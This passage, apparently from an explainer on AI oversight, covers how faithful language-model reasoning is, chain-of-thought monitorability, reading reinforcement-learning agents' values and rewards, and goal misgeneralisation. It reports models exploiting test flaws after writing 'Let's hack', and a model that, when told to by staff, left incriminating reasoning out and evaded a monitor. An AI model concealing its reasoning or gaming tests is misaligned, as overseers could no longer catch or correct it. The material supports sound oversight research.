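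All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool or when they had to infer the preference. Unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the same words came from a tool rather than the user's message. A second judge from another company reproduced the pattern, although it found more recorded decisions for every model.

When the models were told to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain how it affected the answer, the gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models began to omit more of what came from the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. So the manager can't infer much when the agent doesn't mention the email, and she can't rely on an instruction to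 fix this.

### Would this change your answer?

She can run the agent 30 times with the email and 30 times without it. If it starts the pump before five on 27 of the runs with the email and 3 of the runs without it, the email caused the difference, regardless of how the agent explained its decision.

We can also judge an explanation by whether it helps a person predict what the model would do with a different input. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this test to thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted. They sampled 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and used a language model to pick out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each case by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times, and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

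In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining this line of code:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

"Random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the result ranges from 2 to 11, but Gemma said it ranged from 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names caused the error, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when the investigating agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

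Each investigation yields claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped those in between. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The researchers scored these estimates by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

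For Gemma, Opus scored 0.81 using only the conversation. Activation oracles and similar tools did not improve this score, although they had helped with models trained to conceal a behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues also asked two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to explain their own behaviour. They gave the explanations to five other models of varying ability, but none of the five predicted the effects of the edits better than it had from the conversation alone. Training the Qwen models to write better explanations helped the weaker of the five models but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues mention a more favourable result by Mayne and colleagues, who asked models to explain classifications of data in tables. Such decisions have few possible causes, so they may be easier to explain.

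Before training, asking a model directly about a hint worked no better. When the smaller Qwen model was shown one of its own answers and asked whether that answer would change without the hint, it answered yes almost every time, whether or not the hint had mattered. The larger model almost always answered no, and it identified none of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict on a moral dispute.

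Models can learn to predict the effects of edits. After training on tens of thousands of measured examples, both Qwen models predicted new cases about as well as Opus. But they may have learned to do this as an outside observer would. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, Qwen predicted its own behaviour no better than Llama did. Llama likewise had no advantage when both were trained on data about Llama. An earlier study found that these two models did have an advantage in predicting themselves, though only on planted hints, so the question remains open.

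These models had answered without a chain of thought. When Karvonen and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason first, Opus scored 0.87, and they think the visible reasoning probably helped. But the reasoning still left out some important causes. When the model was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. In one response, the stated reason was the show's popularity, but the show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

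In another case, a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. When an invented name replaced Wilson's, it wrote about a peace-seeking leader in only 3 of 30. What the model had learned about the real Wilson had overridden the request, but a reader of its reasoning wouldn't have known, because in 27 of the 30 chains of thought the model planned the story without mentioning how to portray him.

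Investigations like these cost about two dollars each, so an overseer who can run the model should usually test a suspected cause instead of asking the model about it. She can't test a cause this way if she can't edit it out of the prompt. For instance, a model may behave well because it has recognised the situation as a test, and there may be no particular phrase she can remove to prevent that.

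### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

An overseer can catch misbehaviour without a complete account of each decision, as long as signs of misbehaviour appear in the text often enough for her to notice them. Researchers call this property monitorability. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations made the best-known case for relying on it. They proposed that an automated monitor read the chains of thought and flag suspicious ones, so that the developer can block or investigate the action.

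Some researchers argue that reading a model's chain of thought can help overseers catch dangerous plans, for two reasons. First, the most dangerous acts, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning, which a transformer has to do partly in text. Second, models often write down their intentions even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests. Developers have also used chains of thought to discover that a test was faulty or that a model had recognised it as a test.

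The hint experiments are weaker evidence against the first part than they may seem. Choosing the professor's answer takes no planning, so a model has no need to write about it. Gema and colleagues, whose results have the same limitation, asked a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect answers that followed the user's preference. It scored an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, and access to the chain of thought added at most 0.02. That is a poor result for monitoring small influences, but it is little evidence about whether a monitor would notice an elaborate plan. Korbak and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning, and they warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

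Developers can track monitorability over time. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate two aspects of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A model could score well on both and still omit something that influenced its answer, such as the order of a list, because a reader can follow the argument to the same answer without knowing about that influence.

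Korbak and colleagues called monitorability fragile because it depends on how developers build and train their models. A model's chain of thought may drift away from ordinary English if training rewards only correct results, and it may become a worse guide to the model's decision if training rewards reasoning that looks good. Showing chains of thought to users could also reduce monitorability, since it would give developers a reason to make them presentable. New architectures could let models do more reasoning without writing it down.

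In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). The accompanying model card, as quoted by The Stack, describes the decrease as "substantial". Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which its staff had instructed the model to avoid detection. It also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that there is no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

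A model that can evade a monitor when told to won't necessarily do so unprompted. But better behaviour doesn't make up for a model becoming harder to monitor, because developers use monitoring to catch cases in which their other tests of behaviour were wrong.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra also uses a new design, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, which leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. Such designs generally pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so a model can take more steps before it has to write anything. This weakens the argument that long reasoning must pass through the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, criticised the original news report for causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the design. OpenAI's overview doesn't name the design as the cause of the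 decrease, but it concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

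## What does a reinforcement-learning agent let an overseer read?

The reinforcement-learning agent that sets the heat pump's power produces no chain of thought for the manager to read. But many such agents compute a number for each action they could take and choose the action with the highest number. If the log for 4 a.m. contains "high heat: 8" and "low heat: 5.2", the manager can see that the agent chose high heat because it had the higher number, but she has to know what the numbers measure to understand the choice any further.

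### From rewards to values

A toy version of the agent controls one room. The state is either "cold" or "warm", the actions are high heat and low heat, and the policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The rewards for each step are:

- In a warm room, low heat earns 1 and the room stays warm.
- In a cold room, high heat earns −1 and the room becomes warm.
- In a cold room, low heat earns −2 and the room stays cold.

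(High heat in a warm room only wastes electricity, so the trained agent never chooses it.)

Later rewards count for less. The discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, determines how much less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 90 per cent and a reward two steps ahead for 81 per cent. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, define the value of a state as the discounted sum of future rewards that an agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. A warm room earns 1 at every step, so its value is:

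1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10

The Bellman equation makes it unnecessary to add up an endless series. It gives the value of an action, usually written Q, in terms of the values one step later. For an agent that always takes the best action:

Q(state, action) = reward + discount × highest Q in the next state

If the next state is uncertain, the equation uses the average over the possible outcomes. For the heating agent it gives:

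Q(warm, low heat) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

Q(cold, high heat) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

Q(cold, low heat) = −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2

The last line uses 8 because the room is still cold after a step of low heat, and high heat is then the best action.

The manager can see from the values 8 and 5.2 that the agent prefers high heat and that, by its estimate, low heat would lose 2.8 points of reward. Had the values been 8 and 7.99, she could have overruled the agent with almost no loss of reward by that estimate. But she can't tell whether the 2.8 points come from comfort or energy. The same two totals could arise if the tenants were equally comfortable either way and electricity was about to become more expensive.

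She can also read the discount factor. The building's agent acts every fifteen minutes, so nine o'clock is 20 steps after four. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point of comfort at nine counts for only 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 points at four. With a factor of 0.99, it would count for 0.82. If the agent never warmed the building in advance, the discount factor would be one of the first settings to check.

### Splitting a value into comfort and energy

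The designers wrote the reward as comfort minus energy cost. In the toy version, suppose a step scores 2 for comfort if it ends with a warm room and −1 if it ends with a cold one. Suppose also that low heat costs 1 and high heat costs 3. The rewards above are then 2 − 1 = 1, 2 − 3 = −1 and −1 − 1 = −2.

Engineers can train the agent to estimate a separate value for each component. They first did this to speed up learning, according to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), and in 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed using the separate values as explanations. For the cold room they are:

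| Action in the cold room | Comfort | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High heat now | 20 | −12 | 8 |
| Low heat now, high heat next | 17 | −11.8 | 5.2 |
| Difference | 3 | −0.2 | 2.8 |

The agent chose high heat for comfort. Choosing low heat would have saved only 0.2 points, because it would have postponed the high heat by just one step. An owner who complains that high heat costs three times as much as low heat can also see this in the table.

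*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this comparison a reward difference explanation. It also describes a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages. If the designers had scored comfort separately for each of the thirty rooms, this shorter explanation might be that the comfort gain in room 12 alone outweighed the extra 0.2 points of energy.

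The components add up to the total only if they are all based on the same future behaviour. If the energy estimate were based on low heat continuing forever, it would be −10 instead of −11.8, and the two parts would add up to 7, which isn't the value of anything the agent would do.

*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) reports the method's use on a robot arm that grasps objects and on a flying agent that lands. But designers have to choose the components before training. If the reward were a single rating from the tenants, the manager would have nothing to split. Even separate values don't show which thermometer reading led the agent to expect a cold room.

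### Tables, networks and search trees

The toy agent can keep its values in a table of four numbers, which the manager can check with the Bellman equation. The whole building would have more than a billion states even if each room could only be cold or warm, so the full agent needs a neural network to estimate the values.

The manager can still read such a network's estimate of the value of any action in any state, but to learn how the network computed it, she needs the same tools as for any other neural network. The estimates can also be wrong. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) mention in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* that DQN, an early deep value network, greatly overestimated values in some Atari games.

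The manager can compare such estimates with later events. Suppose the network gives high heat a value of 8, the reward is −1, and the network gives the next state a value of 6. The reward and the second estimate imply a value of −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4 for high heat, which is 3.6 points below the first estimate. Either the first estimate was too high or something unlikely happened, such as a tenant opening a window. If these differences average out to zero over many nights, the network's estimates are at least consistent with one another.

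Earlier researchers tried to explain value networks with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a screen that affect the value. Iyer and colleagues hid one object at a time in the game Ms. Pac-Man and measured how much the value of the chosen move changed. They then asked 40 people whether a set of maps matched a video clip. People were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A highlighted ghost shows that the ghost matters, but people can explain why in several ways. The agent might be avoiding the ghost or about to eat it, for example.

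An overseer can learn less from a policy network that doesn't estimate values. It might give high heat a probability of 93 per cent, which shows a strong preference but not what the agent would lose by choosing low heat. Engineers often train such a network alongside a value network, called the critic. The agent doesn't need the critic after training, but an overseer can ask the engineers to keep it.

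Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, examined policy networks by switching off groups of units. They trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, to swing up a pole on a cart, and to swing up a pendulum without a cart. Switching off up to half of the first layer generally didn't affect balancing, but it impaired both swing-up tasks. Switching off a small part of the second layer badly affected the two tasks with a cart. Switching off some groups improved performance. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. That is plausible, but they trained a separate network for each task, so their comparison doesn't show that any one network contains both skills.

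An agent that plans with an explicit model and a search tree gives an overseer the fullest record. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes one such agent, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which has a neural network with two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head predicts how the game will end. The search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to explore and the predictions to judge the resulting positions. The engine then plays the move it has explored most often.

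An auditor can open the tree and see which continuations the engine examined and how it rated them. A similar tree for the heat pump would contain sequences such as "high until six, then low", with the predicted rewards. But the tree may omit a good option. MuZero, a related program from Google DeepMind, explores the action with the highest score:

score = estimated value + c × prior × √(all visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this action)

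The prior is the probability from the policy network, and c is about 1.25. After 100 visits, an untried action with a prior of 1 per cent gets a bonus of 0.125. An action with a prior of 50 per cent that the search has already tried 50 times gets almost the same bonus, 0.123. So an option may be missing from the tree only because the policy network gave it a low probability, and the tree doesn't show why.

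### Why a learned model's states may have no names

A chess program can search with the real rules, so a person could set up every position in its tree on a board. MuZero instead searches with a learned model. One part of its network turns an observation into a list of numbers, called the latent state. Another part takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. A third predicts the value and the policy from a latent state.

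MuZero is trained to make its predictions of rewards, values and policies match their targets. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) points out that this training doesn't require the latent states to match anything. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a model can reconstruct images poorly and still be good for making decisions.

The building might lose heat at the same rate on a mild night with a window open as on a freezing night with it shut. If both nights lead to the same rewards, the model can give them the same latent state. The manager would then find no variable that means "window open". The information the model does keep has no fixed format. For example, doubling every number in the latent state and halving the weights that read it would leave all the predictions unchanged.

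Latent states can still have a recognisable structure. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plots the latent states of an agent that has to drive a car out of a valley. States the car could soon move between ended up close together, and so did states with similar values. The researchers could see this because they knew the car's real position and speed for every point. For a model of a whole building, the manager might not have the true states to compare with the latent ones.

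An overseer might also want to use the learned model to find out what would have happened if the pump had stayed off until six. Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games and compared their models with the real games. The models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate other policies, and became less accurate the more a policy differed from the agent's own behaviour. MuZero partly avoids this weakness when it acts, because the prior directs the search towards familiar actions. This doesn't help the overseer, whose question is about an action the agent may hardly ever have tried.

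### Plans in a network that nobody told to plan

An agent without an explicit model or search tree may still plan internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans in an agent called DRC that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. DRC's designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. It passes the board through its three layers three times before each move.

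Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They tested this in three stages:

1. They trained small linear probes on the activations at each square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and another the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either could also answer "never". These probes did much better than probes that read the board directly.
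2. They drew the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some routes changed when they led to an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate.
3. They built levels with a short route and a long one. By adding the probes' directions to the activations, they marked the short route as "never" and pointed the agent towards the long one. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

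The third stage had the following success rates, compared with adding random directions of similar size:

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the agent's routes guide its moves. The evidence that it evaluates the routes is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which a bad route disappeared.

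Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network with the same design and didn't need probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square. In a "path channel", a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Clearing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Clearing only 37 path channels, chosen at random to make the groups equal in size, still reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

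The researchers could then read much of the planning method from the weights. Some weights start a route at a box or target, and others extend it one square at a time. Walls put negative numbers into the path channels, and these numbers spread back along the route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers used this knowledge to get a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level, by multiplying its route-extending weights by 1.4.

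This is one of the most complete traces of a learned agent, because an account of the weights holds for every input, while an attribution graph covers only one. Still, 21 of the 96 channels have no label. The trace also shows how a value can differ from what an overseer would expect. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step in Sokoban, so longer routes should have lower values. Taufeeque and colleagues think the path channels work somewhat like values, but the numbers in them don't fall with distance. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first.

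Finding all this took skilled researchers a long time. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI research agents could do the work. They gave a team of agents the trained Sokoban player and asked whether it formed internal plans, but withheld the results of Bush and colleagues. On average, the team recovered 75.8 per cent of 11 findings. It did better at finding variables with probes than at changing them or explaining how the plans arose, and it did not discover that the player searches from both ends. The agents knew from the question what to look for, which an overseer of an unfamiliar system may not know.

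### When the value and the choice disagree

Researchers have also found planning inside Leela's neural network when it chooses moves without the search tree. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network uses information about moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the evidence for the seventh is weak. The network also processes alternative sequences, since disturbing the squares that matter for one sequence often made it choose another.

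But the network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead supports. Sandmann and colleagues used a version of the logit lens to read the move each layer would choose. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, and most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice. In 68.3 per cent of cases, the final layers had replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers reduced the network's late bias towards safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

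In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after the policy head's choice, so an auditor who read only the values would have expected a different move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of the weight on the winning move, so the reward did not cause the policy head's error either.

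The toy heating agent's code picks the action with the highest value, so its actions always match its values. If a separate policy network chooses the action, the manager has to check that the action matches the values before she uses them to explain the choice.

### One cold morning, twenty decisions

When a tenant complains that a room is cold at nine o'clock, the temperature is the result of at least 20 decisions, one every fifteen minutes since four. Each decision changed what the agent observed next. High heat at four, for example, raises the temperature at a quarter past, which may lead the agent to switch to low heat. The manager could change one input to the heating forecast and keep the others fixed, but she can't do the same with one decision in the log, because it affects the later ones. To work out what a different decision would have led to, she needs a simulator of the building,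 or a learned model with the weaknesses that He and colleagues found.

The agent's earlier actions also helped produce the state in which it made the decision. If the overseer asks why the pump started at four, the values may show that the rooms were cold, but the rooms may have been cold because the agent had turned the heating down at midnight.

With accurate values, she can divide the blame for a bad result. Suppose the toy agent, faced with a cold room, wrongly chooses low heat twice before it chooses high heat. The sequence is worth:

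−2 + 0.9 × (−2 + 0.9 × 8) = 2.68

The best choice was worth 8, so the two mistakes cost 5.32 points. Each of them gave up 8 − 5.2 = 2.8 points at the time, and the second counts for 90 per cent because it came a step later:

2.8 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 5.32

If the agent made mistakes because its values were wrong, an overseer who used those values to trace the mistakes would blame the wrong steps. Finding the responsible steps is harder when a reward comes only at the end, as in chess. An earlier survey with the same main title, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes EDGE, a method that learns from many episodes which steps contributed to the final reward.

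### What the log of a language-model agent leaves out

Language-model agents also act step by step, and overseers mostly follow them through action logs. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model receives the shopping instruction, its past actions, the current page and the available buttons, then produces one action. A log shows what the agent saw, what it did and what happened next. It may also include the agent's written reasoning, which can leave out some of what caused its decision.

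The log doesn't normally show how the agent rated the buttons it didn't press, and it has no entry for a tool the agent should have used but didn't. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that logs are useful after an action but don't expose the model's internal state before it. The paper uses probes on autoencoder features to look for signs of missed and unnecessary tool calls in that state.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, show how much the internal state can add to the logs. They had three language models find their way across a small grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares. The models often moved back and forth between the same squares, and the weakest did so in 81.2 per cent of its attempts. No one could tell from the logs alone whether the models had failed to work out which move was better or had worked it out and not acted on it.

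Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to read the value of each move from the models' activations. In 34 to 58 per cent of the situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. In less than 2 per cent, the model chose the best move but the probe missed it. In WebShop, where the probe compared pairs of products, the corresponding figures were 40 to 44 per cent and 8 to 13 per cent.

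The probes may have computed part of the evaluation rather than read it from the model. Changing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the model's choices, which suggests that the model hardly used what the probe read. Another method, based on how activations naturally differ between better and worse actions, had more effect. Combined with the probe, it raised one model's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1.

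Probes reveal less about an agent's longer plans. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the best probe predicted a navigating model's next move 66 per cent of the time, but predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7 per cent of the time. Guessing all five would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time, so the activations held some information about the later moves.

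An overseer can sometimes recover this information later. If the log contains the exact text the model received and produced, someone with the same weights can run that text through the model again and record the activations. A customer with only the log can't do this, and neither can the developer if it has deleted that version of the model.

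## Can an overseer tell which objective a trained system pursues?

The heating agent's designers wrote down its reward, so the manager can read that the agent gains points for comfort and loses them for using energy. A feedback controller uses its setpoint every time it acts, and an influence diagram uses its utilities, but most reinforcement-learning agents don't use their reward after training. (MuZero is a partial exception, because it searches with predicted rewards.) The reward shaped the heating agent's weights, but the manager wants to know what the trained agent now pursues.

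Suppose electricity was cheapest at four in the morning throughout training, and the agent learned to start the heat pump then. It may have learned to heat when electricity is cheap, or to heat at four. Either rule would have earned the same reward and would explain the start on that Tuesday in January.

### Intention, reward, behaviour and internal objective

People use "objective" to mean several things, which can differ. The designers wanted to keep the tenants comfortable at a reasonable cost, but the written reward only approximates this. The comfort score falls whenever a room moves away from 21 degrees, so a room at 21 degrees scores the same at four in the morning, when nobody is there, as it does at nine. An agent that heats an empty building may therefore be maximising its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

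An agent's behavioural objective is the reward it appears to be maximising, judging by what it does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for agents whose behaviour in a new situation no longer fits their training reward. An observer can propose a behavioural objective without looking inside the agent.

An internal objective is a network's internal representation of a result, which it uses to choose its actions. The experiments on the Sokoban player came close to finding one. They showed that the network represented routes and that changing a represented route changed its moves, but they did not identify what made the network select one route over another, which would be the internal objective.

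A system may also have no objective in this sense. If the heating agent has only a habit of starting at four, calling that habit an objective adds nothing. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a "device" that follows a fixed policy:

P(behaviour | agent) = sum over rewards of P(behaviour | reward) × prior(reward)

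P(behaviour | device) = sum over policies of P(behaviour | policy) × prior(policy)

The priors represent how plausible each reward or policy was beforehand. Langosco and colleagues attribute an objective to the system only if the behaviour is more probable for an agent than for a device.

The manager could try a simple version of this with the electricity supplier's help. Suppose the cheapest hour moves from four to two, and that an agent that saves money would then start at two on 90 per cent of nights, while a device with a habit of starting at four would start at two on only 5 per cent. A start at two is then 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. If the tariff never changes, she could watch for years without learning which explanation is right.

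### Different rewards, the same choices

Even if an overseer is sure that a system pursues a reward, she can't tell which one from its choices alone. For example, multiplying every reward by ten changes none of the system's choices.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much less obvious way to change a reward without changing the best choices. Engineers often add extra rewards during training to guide an agent towards a distant goal, which they call reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, they assign a number F to every state, called its potential, and use a new reward R′:

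R′ = R + discount × F(next state) − F(state)

Suppose the toy heating agent has F(warm) = 5 and F(cold) = 0, with the same discount factor of 0.9 as before:

| Step | Original reward | Calculation | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High heat in a cold room | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 | 3.5 |
| Low heat in a cold room | −2 | −2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 | −2 |
| Low heat in a warm room | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 | 0.5 |

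The two rewards look like different objectives. The original charges the agent for high heat and pays it for a warm room, while the new one pays it seven times as much for high heat as for keeping the room warm. But the Bellman equation gives:

Q(warm, low heat) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5

Q(cold, high heat) = 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8

Q(cold, low heat) = −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2

The agent still chooses high heat in a cold room, and the manager would find the same 8 and 5.2 in the log. Only the value of a warm room has changed, from 10 to 5.

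The choices stay the same because the added terms cancel out over time. At each step the agent gains the discounted potential of the next state, and one step later it pays that potential back. What remains is:

total new reward = total original reward − F(first state)

Every plan that starts in the same state loses the same amount, so the best plan remains the best.

A bonus can change the best plan if the agent keeps it after undoing the step that earned it. Suppose the agent can also switch the heating off in a warm room, which makes the room cold and earns −1. If the designers add 5 points whenever a cold room becomes warm, heating a cold room earns 4. Keeping a room warm is still worth 10, but repeatedly letting it cool and reheating it is worth about 13.7. With potential-based shaping, the agent loses an extra 5 points when it lets the room cool, so the cycle is worth −15 and staying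 warm is worth 5. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that lack this kind of offsetting deduction. They also prove that, apart from multiplying rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only such change that preserves the best plan in every environment.

Watching the agent learn might not help either. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent trained with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the original rewards but starts with different value estimates. For a broad class of policies, the two agents' behaviour is indistinguishable throughout training.

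### Which evidence narrows the choice

Some kinds of evidence reveal more about a reward than others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of a given kind. Their main results, for an environment that doesn't change, include:

| Evidence | Rewards that still fit |
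|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any reward that makes the same actions best |
| How often an agent with a known error pattern picks each action | Rewards that differ by shaping, or that have the same average for each action |
| The exact value of every action in every state | Rewards with the same average for each action |
| Slightly unreliable comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, down to single steps | Only the true one, for steps that can occur |

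An overseer can learn more about an agent's reward if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. If the reward for low heat in a cold room were −20 instead of −2, a perfect agent would still always choose high heat, so the manager would see no difference. Suppose instead that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the action's value. With values of 8 for high heat and 5.2 for low heat, it would choose low heat in a cold room about 5.7 per cent of the time. With the reward of −20, it would do so about once in a billion choices. The shaped reward, however, would still give 5.7 per cent, because it leaves the difference between the values at 2.8.

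If the manager can read the values directly, she can solve the Bellman equation for the reward. Suppose high heat in a cold room has a value of 8 and leads to a warm room with a value of 10. Its reward must then be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. If the warm room's value were 5 instead, the reward would be 3.5. So if the values are accurate, she can distinguish two rewards that she couldn't tell apart from the system's choices alone.

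These results assume that the overseer knows how the agent turns values into choices. If she doesn't, she also can't tell whether an agent that keeps rooms warm values warmth and chooses well, or values cold and chooses badly. Engineers often infer rewards from people's choices, but Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely choose perfectly and rarely make errors in exactly the assumed pattern.

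The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. If the manager only wants to predict what a perfectly rational agent will do in the same building, any reward that makes the same actions best is enough. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose high heat warms a cold room only half the time. One reward gives 1 when it works and −3 when it doesn't, and another gives −1 either way. Both average −1, so even the exact values can't distinguish them. If the owner then insulates the building so that high heat always works, the first reward gives 1 and the second still gives −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if a reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, a reward that fitted all the earlier evidence can have any average value where the action's effects change.

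Under their framework, testing a system in several different environments can help identify its objective, because evidence from each environment can rule out rewards that fit the evidence from the others. The manager would therefore learn more from one night with an unusual tariff than from another month of ordinary nights.

### The coin at the end of the level

The manager needs all this inference because a trained agent may not pursue the reward its designers wrote, as Langosco and colleagues showed. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

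The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than its reward. If the agent had fallen into the first pit, that would have been a failure of capability instead.

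The reward in CoinRun was exactly what the designers wanted, and an overseer who read it would have predicted that the agent would go for the coin. "Move right" was a proxy, or stand-in, that matched the reward perfectly in training and was probably easier to learn. Similarly, the heating agent's habit of starting at four could be a proxy for cheap electricity.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze. When they then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in about 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward was compatible with pursuing either the colour or the shape, because the two always appeared together in the training mazes. In a third game, agents earned points for opening chests, each of which took one key. They had trained with too few keys to open every chest. When keys were plentiful,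 they collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed their points.

A researcher has to rule out incompetence before calling this the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does so for the game with keys by using levels in which the player can reach at most three chests. A player that carries more than three keys can clearly find objects, but it is collecting too many keys.

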